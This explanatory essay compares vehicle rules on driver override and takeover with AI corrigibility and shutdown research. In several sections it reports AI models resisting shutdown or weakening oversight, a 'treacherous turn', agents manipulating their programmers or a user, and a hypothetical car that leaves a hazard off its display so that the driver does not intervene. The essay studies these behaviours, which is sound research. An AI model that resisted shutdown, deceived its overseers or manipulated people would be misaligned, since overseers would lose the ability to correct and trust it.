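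*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that no single reward function can meet all five requirements of 2015 in every setting where an agent maximises the discounted sum of that reward and can switch itself off or tamper with the reward. This helps to explain why ten years of work had produced only partial solutions. A complete solution would therefore need an agent of a different design. Soares and colleagues had already suggested that it might mean abandoning utility maximisation.

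### What developers train for

Today's developers rely more on training than on proofs. Anthropic, for example, says it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. This behaviour includes much of what the 2015 definition of corrigibility requires, but no theorem guarantees that the model will learn it.

Thornley had already given two reasons for caution about training an agent not to interfere with its shutdown button. The agent might learn to avoid only the ways of interfering it met in training, when there are many others, such as giving misleading arguments or making copies of itself that ignore the button. Or it might learn a general aversion to interfering that is too weak to stop it when the stakes are unusually high. In 2024 nobody understood these systems well enough to rule out either possibility.

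Thorstad is more optimistic about the first. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if albino snakes never came up in training. On this view, a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests should honour unfamiliar ones too. That is probably right for most requests, but a shutdown mechanism has to work in rare cases too. Experiments that Thorstad reviews, and incidents that developers have disclosed, show that current models sometimes resist shutdown or weaken oversight. Thorstad considers the experiments too limited to support predictions of catastrophe. Broader tests are on the way. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) offers a method for turning any trajectory, the record of what an agent did on a task, into a test of how the agent responds to shutdown.

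## The vehicle rules and corrigibility compared

The vehicle rules and the definition of corrigibility were written with different failures in mind. The table compares the rules for a Level 3 car with the 2015 paper on corrigibility and the work that followed it.

| | Vehicle rules | Corrigibility research |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the transfer of control | The car, with a takeover request, or the driver, with an override | The programmers, by pressing a button; an agent that provokes a press has failed |
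| Who or what may be unreliable | Mainly the driver, who may be asleep, distracted or drunk, but also parts that can break | Mainly the agent's goal, which the programmers may have got wrong; in later papers, also the person giving the order |
| What the machine wants | Nothing; it has requirements to meet | The highest possible score on its utility function |
| What a safe stop is | A standstill, with rules on braking, lights, lane changes and moving off again | An open problem; the 2015 paper assumes that the programmers can already describe one |
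| How people may change the machine | The manufacturer updates the software; under UN rules, changes that affect the approval need an extension | The programmers may change anything, including the goal, and the agent must not resist |
| What counts as a test | Set manoeuvres on a track, drives on public roads and a check of the manufacturer's documents | A proof that the agent gains nothing by interfering or, more recently, trials of its behaviour |

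### Who has to pass a check

Soares and colleagues expected programmers to get an agent's goal wrong at first. They called the normal utility function a "first stab" and treated it as "potentially flawed, and therefore untrusted". Their model does not include the case of programmers pressing the button by mistake.

The UNECE rules treat a working automated lane keeping system (ALKS) as fit to drive and check the driver instead, which is almost the reverse of the 2015 corrigibility model. During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the driver is also attentive. In the 2015 model, the button works without any check that the person pressing it is attentive.

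This is probably because nobody has to carry on the agent's work after a shutdown. A car at 100 km/h still needs a driver when the system switches off, so it matters whether the person taking over can drive safely, as well as whether they have the right to do so.

The vehicle rules and corrigibility also differ on whose orders count. In the shutdown problem, only the programmers give orders. In a car, the driver can override the system, but only the manufacturer, who isn't present during the drive, can rewrite it. NHTSA's 28 examples of driving skills, published in 2016, also include following police officers and construction workers who direct traffic, and responding to members of the public who do so after a crash. A car therefore has to determine whether a person waving their arms in the road is directing traffic, a problem that a system with a single shutdown button avoids.

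### The five requirements applied to a car

Soares and colleagues pointed out that simple agents are easy to shut down, and that problems arise only when an agent can consider options such as disabling its shutdown code, blocking the shutdown button, manipulating its programmers or building other agents without buttons. An ordinary driving controller cannot consider any of these options, because it turns sensor data into steering and braking and does not represent its own shutdown. It therefore meets most of the 2015 requirements for corrigibility trivially.

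**An incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.** The rules on override and the dedicated switch closely match this criterion, though they prescribe the car's behaviour, not its incentives. Implementing them in the controller takes a few lines of code, although choosing the force threshold is harder. The match isn't perfect, because an ALKS may suppress a dangerous input and may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre.

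No vehicle rule deals with the corrigibility requirement that a machine have no incentive to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. The list of topics for the UN draft of November 2018, in the GlobalAutoRegs database, covers driver availability, the takeover request, information to the driver, the minimal-risk manoeuvre and the emergency manoeuvre, but not the machine's incentives. More recent meeting notes listed by GlobalAutoRegs leave open whether to add "human oversight and system controllability" as a new entry in another document, and it is unclear whether that entry would cover incentives.

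The controller has no such incentive, since it can't represent a driver who is about to take the wheel. That could change if it learned while driving. Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot learned to stay indoors because people kept switching it off outside, even without a model of the switch. So a controller meets this requirement trivially only if it also doesn't learn from overrides, which makes the limits on learning in use more valuable than they first appear.

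**No incentive to cause a press.** Taken literally, this condition would rule out the takeover request, which exists to make a person take control. But the request is made openly, and the manufacturer has to declare in advance what triggers it. The troubling case is a car that hands over control just before a crash so that the crash counts as the driver's. This resembles the agent in the 2015 paper that arranges its own shutdown whenever a coin lands tails. The UN rules make this difficult for the car because the system has to keep driving during the request and the handover is logged. The motive would be the manufacturer's, however, since the controller does not act to avoid blame.

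Corrigibility also requires any other agents that a system builds to obey shutdown commands. Cars don't build other agents, so the vehicle rules have no direct counterpart. The closest is the rule against switching automatically to another steering or speed-control mode when the ALKS goes off, since such a switch would leave a second program in charge.

The broader definition of corrigibility also covers broken safety measures, which the vehicle rules handle well. An ALKS has to check itself continuously for failures, and the driver can't switch it on unless it passes that check and the data recorder works. Soares and colleagues found it hard to say how much effort an agent should put into preserving its shutdown function. If it had to do so "at all costs", it might waste resources on repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. In a car, engineers decide how much checking is enough,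 and the controller can't do more.

**Otherwise, pursue the normal goal.** UNECE requires an ALKS to manage all situations, obey the traffic rules and cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. This is hard for any controller. Uber's test car in Tempe had no incentive to resist its operator, but it still failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle.

Car engineers spend most of their effort on the requirement that "Corrigibility" (2015) largely takes for granted, and they meet most of the others with little extra work. A controller's good record of accepting override is poor evidence of how an agent that can plan to avoid its own shutdown would behave.

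### Describing the stop and measuring the person

The vehicle rules are much more specific about what happens after the machine stops performing its task. UNECE sets a braking target, lists places to stop and forbids the car to move off again without manual input, whereas Soares and colleagues had to assume that such a specification existed.

Shutdown would be fairly easy to specify for an agent that runs on a single computer and has hardly affected the outside world. It could save its state to disk and turn off the power. Shutdown is much harder to specify for an agent that first has to dispose of dangerous materials, because the agent might satisfy the wording of the instruction in a way that nobody intended.

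A car is closer to the easy case, since it is one machine and anybody can tell when it has stopped. A deceleration limit of 4 m/s² doesn't help someone design an agent that manages a building site. The method could still be useful: defining the end state, listing the situations in which a stop might begin, and testing the route from each to that state.

The vehicle rules also measure whether a person is able to take control. The 2015 paper has nothing comparable, and the off-switch game only gives the human an error rate. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, went further by making the person part of the definition. Their "shutdown instructability" has three conditions:

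- **Obedience.** If a person requests a shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1, along with any agents it has created.
- **Vigilance.** The person requests a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, stopping is better on average than letting the agent continue. The agent has to ensure that this holds, for example by not deceiving them.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down leaves the person, on average, no worse off than a neutral outcome, which counts as 0.

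Carey and Everitt proved that an agent meeting all three conditions is worth at least 0 to the person on average. Caution means that stopping is worth at least 0. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant person requests a shutdown and the obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, so it is also worth at least 0. Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant person would have no reason to shut it down.

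An automated lane keeping system (ALKS) is not strictly obedient, because it may suppress a driver's input. Caution helps to explain other UN rules, such as the one that keeps the system on when a driver brakes with their hands off the wheel.

At Level 3, the woman answering her mail in the motorway queue can count as vigilant, because she knows little about the traffic and, given what she knows, letting a generally safe car continue is the better choice. The guarantee covers only the average outcome, so she could still have a crash that she would have prevented by looking up. Carey and Everitt add that a person with more information can remain vigilant while requesting fewer shutdowns. A takeover request gives her some of that information when she most needs it.

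"Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms" uses the term "shutdown alignment" for systems that shut down when they need to, without waiting for an instruction. The minimal-risk manoeuvre is closer to this than to obedience, because the car stops when nobody responds to its takeover request.

The German Ethics Commission had a concern similar to the problem of the indispensable agent. Its report, published by BMVI, warns in a section on "irreversible subjugation" to technical systems that people lose skills they don't constantly practise and may then be unable to act autonomously. Although a car doesn't plan this, a driver who has half forgotten how to drive is less able in practice to switch the automation off.

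### What a test can show

The original UN regulation contains specific tests of behaviour. An ALKS has to avoid a slower car that cuts in if the car leaves enough room and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before a set point. It also has to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h. Where the regulation gives no figure, UNECE used the standard of a "competent and careful human driver". A proposed clarification, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, separates the physical tests from checks that the system complies with the rest of the text.

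Track tests suit software that stays the same between updates. If the driver can override the steering on the test track, the driver can very probably override it on a similar stretch of motorway.

Tests of behaviour are weaker evidence about an agent that plans ahead. Soares and colleagues mention a possibility that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", in which an agent pursues the goal its programmers intended only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. Until then it would pass the same tests as an agent that really had that goal. This is the main reason to study incentives as well as behaviour.

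Proofs about incentives apply only to the model they assume, and real systems may not resemble that model. Soares and colleagues stressed that they did not expect to use their techniques to attach shutdown buttons to real agents.

Carey and Everitt defined the agent's behaviour instead, partly because behaviour is easier to test. Their definition doesn't require access to the agent's internals or assume that the agent maximises utility. They acknowledge that it permits some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power, and still meet the definition's three conditions.

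### How far the rules gave vehicles goals

The 2016 American text comes closest to describing a car with goals. Under ethical considerations, NHTSA named safety, mobility and legality as three "reasonable objectives of most vehicle operators" that can conflict. In its example, a double-parked vehicle blocks the car's way on a two-lane road. To keep moving, the car has to cross a double yellow line, which most states forbid, and risk meeting oncoming traffic.

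NHTSA wrote that the car could resolve this conflict in several ways, depending on its programmed rules or even on settings chosen by the driver or another occupant. It also recognised that safety goals can conflict with each other, as when protecting the people in one car endangers those in another.

These are the objectives of people who operate vehicles, and the car has them only through its programming. NHTSA put "driver" in quotation marks when it meant the computer. The Commission took the same care with "decide" in Rule 5, where a vehicle has to choose between two evils.

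One passage in the 2016 policy is closer to alignment researchers' concerns. NHTSA warned that programming can create an implicit decision rule with serious ethical consequences even if nobody intended one, and mentioned machine learning as one way a car's choices come about.

Soares and colleagues give an example from electronics of an unintended result. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers.

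NHTSA's remedy was to make ethical choices "consciously and intentionally", and to develop the algorithms openly with regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. That should reduce mistakes in the specification. Corrigibility is meant to let people correct the mistakes that remain. Because a car doesn't resist a recall, NHTSA could rely on recalls and software updates to fix them.

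The 2017 guidance dropped the separate headings for ethical considerations, privacy, and registration and certification. In an endnote, NHTSA still called ethics and privacy important and referred readers to its website, but did not explain the change. The double-line example stayed in the element on traffic law, where NHTSA expected cars to safely handle situations in which a human driver might briefly break the law. The conflict remained, but NHTSA no longer described it as one between objectives.

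Dropping the element probably made little difference to override. None of the three objectives is to stay in control, and NHTSA never discussed whether pursuing them might create an incentive for a car to do so. The mobility objective could in principle create one. If a system scores each trip by how soon it ends, and takeovers usually cause delays, trips will usually score higher when the driver does not take over.

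The UN rules leave less room for such trade-offs. UNECE defines the driving task as controlling the vehicle's movements, which doesn't include choosing a destination. The rules make safety and compliance with traffic law requirements, often with specific figures. In the original regulation, a car at 60 km/h has to stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. It may be closer only temporarily, for instance when another vehicle cuts in, and may not shorten the gap to arrive sooner.

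A manufacturer can still meet these requirements with a system that optimises. Driving software commonly compares possible paths over the next few seconds and picks the one with the best calculated score, so it is goal-directed in that narrow sense. The shutdown problem could arise only if the software's calculations also included what the driver might do to it and how to influence the driver's actions.

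### When a calculating car would obey

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a system calculates whether to honour each steering input from the driver. Honouring a correct input gains 10, honouring a wrong one costs 50, and refusing counts as 0. If *p* is the probability that the input is correct, honouring it is worth:

10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 60*p* − 50

This is positive only if *p* is above 50/60, or about 0.83. A system that estimates a 75% chance that the driver is right would refuse the input, because a wrong input loses five times as much as a correct one gains.

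The Commission's reason for override does not fit this calculation well. The calculation treats the driver's action only as evidence of what is safe, whereas the Commission valued personal autonomy even when the decision was unreasonable. One could add a bonus for respecting the driver's choice, whether or not it is correct. A bonus of 20 lowers the threshold to 0.5, and with a bonus above 50 the system always obeys. But someone would have to choose the bonus. The Commission left such trade-offs to a democratic process, so it probably would not have wanted a manufacturer to settle them in code.

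Alignment researchers would worry more about *p*, the system's own estimate. Suppose the system refuses 100 inputs that it rates as 80% likely to be correct. If the estimate is right, honouring them would have gained 800 and lost 1,000, so refusing avoids a net loss of 200. If 95 of the inputs were in fact correct, honouring them would have gained 950 and lost 250, so refusing forgoes a net gain of 700. The system can't detect this error by repeating the calculation, since it would use the same faulty estimate. The system also estimates the stakes, so if it has failed to detect a car coming the wrong way, it will underestimate the benefit of swerving.

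The UN rule on suppressing inputs limits this problem but does not remove it, because the rule still depends on what the car detects. A general estimate that the driver is probably wrong is not enough for the car to suppress the driver's input. It may do so only when a collision is imminent, a situation engineers can reproduce on a track.

A stricter rule could make the system honour every input, but it would not change how the system scores the outcome. Suppose the system estimates that 70% of inputs are correct. Each input then has an expected value of 7 − 15 = −8, so the system would score 8 more for every input it could prevent. A controller that only steers and brakes cannot plan to do this. A more capable system that also chose what to show on the dashboard could leave a hazard off the display, so that the driver saw no reason to intervene. A test of the steering would not reveal this,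 because the wheel would still yield every time the driver pulled on it.

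## Why the two literatures hardly met

Between 2015 and 2020, human-factors engineers and alignment researchers seem to have made very little use of each other's work, even though both would worry about a car that left a hazard off its display so that the driver saw no reason to intervene. Still, several alignment papers used cars as examples, and a research agenda with more than 8,000 supporters named handover in cars as a topic worth studying.

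### What the reference lists contain

One way to test the claim is to search each side's reference lists for work from the other. The vehicle documents might cite work on corrigibility, shutdown or interruptible agents, and the corrigibility papers might cite vehicle regulations, standards for automated driving or takeover experiments.

The table covers two vehicle documents and five papers, four of which are about the shutdown button or obedience. The fifth, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017), extends Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptions to several agents that learn at the same time.

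| Document | Entries | What most of them cover |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 2016 policy | 123 notes | Statutes, federal regulations, engineering standards, crash data |
| BMVI, 2017 report of the Ethics Commission | 29 | Unavoidable crashes, machine ethics, law |
| Soares and colleagues, 2015 | 8 | Decision theory, risks of advanced AI |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | 13 | AI, economics of incentives |
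| El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017 | 27 | Learning by trial and error |
| Milli and colleagues, 2017 | 23 | Inferring what people want, shared control of robots |
| Carey, 2017 | 4 | Earlier papers on the same problem |

None of the 152 entries on the vehicle side concerns corrigibility. The five papers have 75 entries, counting repeats, and none of those entries is a vehicle rule, a driving standard or a takeover experiment.

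About ten of the German entries deal with crashes in which somebody will be hurt whatever the car does. Others belong to machine ethics, including two papers by Thomas Powers on whether a machine could follow Kant's moral philosophy and whether computers can be moral agents. That field is mostly about which principles a machine should act on, whereas corrigibility is about whether people can still change the machine if they chose the wrong ones. Only three entries are clearly about how people work with automation, including Bainbridge's 1983 paper. The footnotes cite a few works that are not in the bibliography, mainly on crash dilemmas and criminal law.

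Reference lists are a crude test, because people read and discuss far more than they cite. No experiment on takeover times appears in NHTSA's notes, for example, even though the agency was giving advice on handovers. The absence of corrigibility from the same notes is therefore weak evidence that nobody at the agency had heard of it. The sample is also small, and leaves out the UN working papers, the corrigibility papers of 2018 and 2019, and conversations at conferences.

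The rule-writers could also hardly have used much of the corrigibility work, because it was only a few weeks old or did not yet exist. When NHTSA issued its policy in September 2016, the 2015 paper was 20 months old, but the off-switch game had not yet appeared. The papers by El Mhamdi and by Milli came out in April and May 2017, and the Commission reported in June.

Alignment researchers could have drawn on earlier work when they began writing about corrigibility. "Ironies of Automation" by Bainbridge had been in print for over thirty years, Gold's takeover experiment dated from 2013, and SAE had published its levels in January 2014. The researchers' silence about driving research is therefore harder to explain than the regulators' silence about corrigibility.

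### Cars as examples

El Mhamdi and colleagues at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, give the most developed driving example. In it, a self-driving car carrying Bob follows one carrying Adam on a narrow road. Both cars keep learning as they drive, gaining reward for arriving quickly and losing some for driving too close to the car in front.

Adam often takes control to brake, and Bob never does. Adam's braking slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore does better by following too closely and accepting the small penalty. Adam's override still works, but he no longer dares to use it, so he cannot safely slow down if his car is going too fast on a snow-covered road.

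Orseau and Armstrong's method does not prevent this if each car applies it separately, because Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's. The Lausanne researchers therefore proposed a new two-part condition. First, interruptions must leave the agents able to keep trying every action in every situation. Second, given the current situation and the actions taken, what an agent learns from one step must not depend on how often people interrupt.

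"Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" proved that agents meet this condition if each can see what all the others do, the learning rule ignores interruptions, and the agents explore enough. Agents that see only their own actions can fail. The proof of this failure uses two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and both score a point if they match. An interruption makes the first agent play 0 and the second play 1.

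Suppose the second agent currently favours 1 and chooses at random in a fifth of rounds. Without interruptions, it plays 0 in 10% of rounds, so the first agent scores 10% of the time when it plays 0. If people interrupt the second agent half the time, that falls to 5%. The first agent then lowers its estimate of the reward for playing 0, because it cannot identify the cause of the drop.

The remedy is to signal to every agent, after each step, whether any agent was interrupted, so that they can all discard the interrupted steps and learn from the rest. On the road, Adam's car would have to signal to Bob's car that Adam had braked, and Bob's car would leave that moment out of its training. The UN rules later required cars to log every override for investigators, but not to signal it to the car behind.

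The paper takes little from driving beyond the setting. Its proofs assume a finite number of situations, which the agents can observe completely. Its cars keep learning to control their speed while in use, which the Commission advised against two months later. They also trade a safe distance for a quicker trip, whereas Regulation No. 157 sets a minimum distance that a system may not shorten to save time.

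Still, the vehicle rules do not cover the danger in the example, which is that a second car makes Adam afraid to brake. They specify how his own car must respond when he brakes.

Milli and colleagues used cars more briefly, to show that obedience has limits. A self-driving car should yield to its owner if she takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a similar point with their example of a toddler on the way to preschool, and added that this limit would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. In these examples, whether the car should yield depends on whether the person can judge the driving.

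The UN drafters later dealt with almost the same case as the child in a self-driving car. They required protection against accidentally switching the system off, and a check that a driver who takes the wheel is paying attention. They and the corrigibility researchers probably reached these ideas independently, since the ideas come easily to anyone who imagines such a case.

Milli and colleagues drew on one neighbouring field, assisted remote control, in which a robot combines a person's commands with its own prediction of what the person is trying to do. This resembles a car that weighs a driver's steering against its own assessment of the road. The obedience research therefore had some contact with practical work on shared control, but not with the work on rules for cars.

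### A research agenda that covered both

The two subjects came closest in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, which grew out of a conference in 2015. The paper was the basis for an open letter that over 8,000 people signed. Russell also co-wrote the off-switch game and the paper on obedience.

The agenda divides research on robust AI into verification, validity, security and control. It summarises control with the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?", which could also briefly describe corrigibility. Under this heading, Russell and colleagues called automated vehicles a "test-bed for effective control-granting techniques" and recommended research on the transition between automated navigation and human control. They hoped this research would also help to identify when control should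 pass between people and computers in general.

At least one leading researcher on off switches had therefore endorsed the idea that handover in cars was relevant to controlling AI. But the passage is in the half of the agenda on short-term priorities, while systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks are covered in the long-term half.

Milli and colleagues cited the agenda two years later to support a remark about catastrophic threats to humanity. They did not mention its recommendation about vehicles, although one of their examples was a driver taking over in the snow.

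### Meaningful human control

Russell and colleagues also used the phrase "meaningful human control" for both vehicles and weapons. The phrase had become common in the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted to say how much a person must contribute to a decision to attack, because pressing a button whenever a computer recommends it did not seem enough.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning, which they also applied to self-driving cars. They set two conditions:

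- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** It is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

On this view, a person can control a car without touching it. The woman answering her mail in the motorway queue may be in control of her car if it responds to what she and its designers have reason to care about, such as not hitting a motorcycle, and if a suitable person can answer for what it does. In Tempe, a person was sitting at the wheel of Uber's car, but the car did not respond to the obvious reason to brake, a pedestrian crossing its path.

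Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio then applied the account to "dual-mode" vehicles, which either a person or a system can drive. Engineers as well as philosophers have since taken up the subject. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on properties that developers should build into AI systems, cites this work along with a framework for automated driving, a study of lorries driving in convoy, and papers on autonomous weapons.

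Research on meaningful human control studied vehicles and weapons, drawing its central ideas from the philosophy of moral responsibility. Its tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, overlaps with corrigibility because a system that ignored its makers' good reasons for switching it off would fail it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to avoid cases where nobody could fairly be held responsible, whereas work on the shutdown problem starts with an agent's incentive to resist being switched off. An agent with a hidden incentive of this kind could appear well controlled until somebody tried to switch it off.

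### Why alignment researchers made little use of driving research

Soares and colleagues wrote that when programmers find a bug in a contemporary AI system, they can simply stop it and change it however they like. They expected difficulty with systems at or above human general intelligence, which "may not exist for some time". They also thought simple agents were easy to switch off, so they had little reason to study the cars of 2015.

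Distance from present technology is a documented explanation, but it fits the first paper better than the later ones. El Mhamdi and colleagues worked with Q-learning, a standard method since 1992, and set their example in a car. They pointed out that installing a kill switch is technically easy and that the hard part is training an agent not to avoid it. If distance from present technology had been the only obstacle, they should have been the first to look at how drivers take over.

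A further reason, inferred from the models, is that they do not include a takeover time. In the off-switch game, the robot announces its plan and waits for as long as the human needs. In the Lausanne paper, an interruption occurs with a certain probability at each step. A car keeps moving while its driver responds, but neither model represents the distance it covers, so a researcher working with either would not have needed Gold's data.

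This explanation would be weaker if some early shutdown models turned out to include the person's reaction time. The authors may also have known the driving research and left it out to keep the models simple. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said they wanted their model to be as simple as possible, and they named several complications for later work, including costs and a second human, but not delay.

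### Why rule-writers did not ask about incentives

The German Commission spent much of its effort on responsibility for accidents. Its section on liability listed ten kinds of party that might share responsibility, from drivers and carmakers to road authorities, mobile networks and map suppliers. It also compared collision avoidance systems to airbags. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to minimise the risk.

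These questions about liability may have left little room for discussing a machine's incentives, but that is an inference, and the American case counts against it. NHTSA left liability to the states and still did not discuss whether a car might avoid an override. A commission interested in liability also had a good reason to ask about incentives, since a car that handed over control just before a crash would shift the blame to its driver.

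The need for measurable requirements better explains the technical rules. NHTSA's notes use braking as an example, with stopping distance as the measure and a maximum of, say, 300 feet (91 metres) as the threshold. Another note explains that European type approval covers only aspects of performance for which a regulation already exists. This keeps the evaluation objective, lets manufacturers know in advance what approval will depend on, and treats them all alike.

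A test laboratory can time a warning or measure the force on a steering wheel, but in 2016 nobody knew how to measure whether a system had an incentive to prevent an override. This is documented, but the claim that the lack of a measure kept the subject out of the rules is an inference, and there is some evidence against it. Regulation No. 157 contains requirements without figures and relies on manufacturers' documents for much of what a track test cannot show. Its drafters could have asked for a written argument that the system gains nothing by discouraging the driver. They probably either did not think of it or saw no need.

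People writing about automated driving rules may have seen no need to consider corrigibility because the systems they had in mind did not learn while driving, and so could not learn to avoid overrides. The Commission's advice to keep systems that learn during use away from safety-critical functions is documented, but its effect on what people chose to study is an inference.

This explanation also works less well for the United States. NHTSA did not ask companies to keep learning out of safety functions. In 2016 it named learning as an advantage of automated vehicles, because each could benefit from the experience of thousands of others, while human drivers repeat the same mistakes. It did not consider that vehicles might learn from people stopping them. Even a ban on learning in use would not prevent a system from anticipating overrides by planning ahead.

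### Different circles, with some overlap

The two groups consisted mostly of different people. The Commission heard nine outside experts, all named in BMVI's report. They spoke about the government's plans, crash dilemmas, data protection, cyber security, control engineering, human-machine interaction, the ethics of new technology and responsibility. None of them came from an alignment group. The speaker on human-machine interaction was the technical director of the German carmakers' association.

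Soares and colleagues presented their paper at an AI conference workshop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supported their research and Carey's. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalised the Berkeley result to less restrictive assumptions. It grew out of a "MIRIx" workshop, one of a series of local meetings linked to the institute.

The two literatures had partly overlapping funding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thanked the Open Philanthropy Project and the Future of Life Institute, which both support work on the risks of advanced AI, as well as the US National Science Foundation and the Berkeley Deep Drive Center, which studies machine learning for cars. So money from automotive research helped to pay for one of the main papers on off switches. The people were not completely separate either, as Russell's part in the research agenda shows.

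The two groups worked in separate circles, which can explain why nobody pointed out a useful paper from the other side, but not why so few people went looking. Few regulators looked, most likely because the cars they expected to approve had no means of resisting an override. Few alignment researchers did, probably because their models left out the details that driving research is good at measuring. Minutes or letters showing that either group had considered the other's work and rejected it would change this assessment.

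### Contact since 2020

Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who had sat on the German Commission, wrote *AI4People* (2021), a set of guidelines for carmakers and policymakers, with Poszler and five other colleagues from universities, a law firm, industry and the public sector. The guidelines take the seven requirements that a European Union expert group had drawn up for AI in general and apply them to cars. Handover and override come under the requirement for "human agency and oversight".

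The guidelines vary the right to override with the level of automation:

- **Up to Level 3:** the driver should be able to override the system at any time.
- **Level 4:** the driver may override it only if this does not undermine the car's safety mechanisms, for example after a delay.
- **Level 5:** no override is necessary.

If the driver is impaired, for instance by alcohol, the car should limit the override and ask for confirmation first. This is stricter than the position of the Commission, which had defended the freedom to make unreasonable decisions.

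Lütge and colleagues justified the delay at Level 4 by arguing that an immediate intervention could disrupt the car's longer-term plan and so increase the risk to everyone. They may well be right about a half-complete lane change, but an alignment researcher would recognise the shutdown problem, in which an agent resists correction because it would interrupt a plan. The guidelines also rely on the car being "technically functional", and a driver may want to intervene because it is not.

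They also suggest that cars could learn drivers' response times from aggregated data and adjust the handover to match, while keeping a safe minimum. That would bring some learning back into a safety-critical function and raise the question of what else the car might learn about its driver.

General rules for AI now contain pieces of both subjects. Once Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act applies, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard or override its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Anyone who had worked on takeover requests or minimal-risk manoeuvres would recognise much of this. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to EU vehicle law.

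The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is closer to corrigibility. It calls for developers of the most capable models to assess risks including loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. So European rules now cover both human intervention and models that might resist it, but in separate texts for different kinds of system.

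The international standards bodies ISO and IEC went furthest in applying handover to AI in general. Their technical specification TS 8200, published in 2024, deals with the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers the process of transferring control, the resources this requires, and how to handle uncertainty during the transfer. The UN drafters had faced the same questions when writing rules for automated driving in motorway queues.

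Research has slowly moved in the same direction. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) cites both work on meaningful human control and a review of how well drivers take over from conditional automation. *When Robots Say No* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for robots that may refuse an order, cites the paper by Milli and colleagues and a standard human-factors article on how far people should trust automation. The second paper therefore links obedience research to human factors, but not to the rules for cars.

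Delft University of Technology now has a Centre for Meaningful Human Control. Its members advised on *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving that the university's AI programme helped to fund. But no published study seems to have tested a vehicle rule, such as the one that lets an automated lane keeping system (ALKS) suppress a driver's steering, against the 2015 corrigibility requirements.
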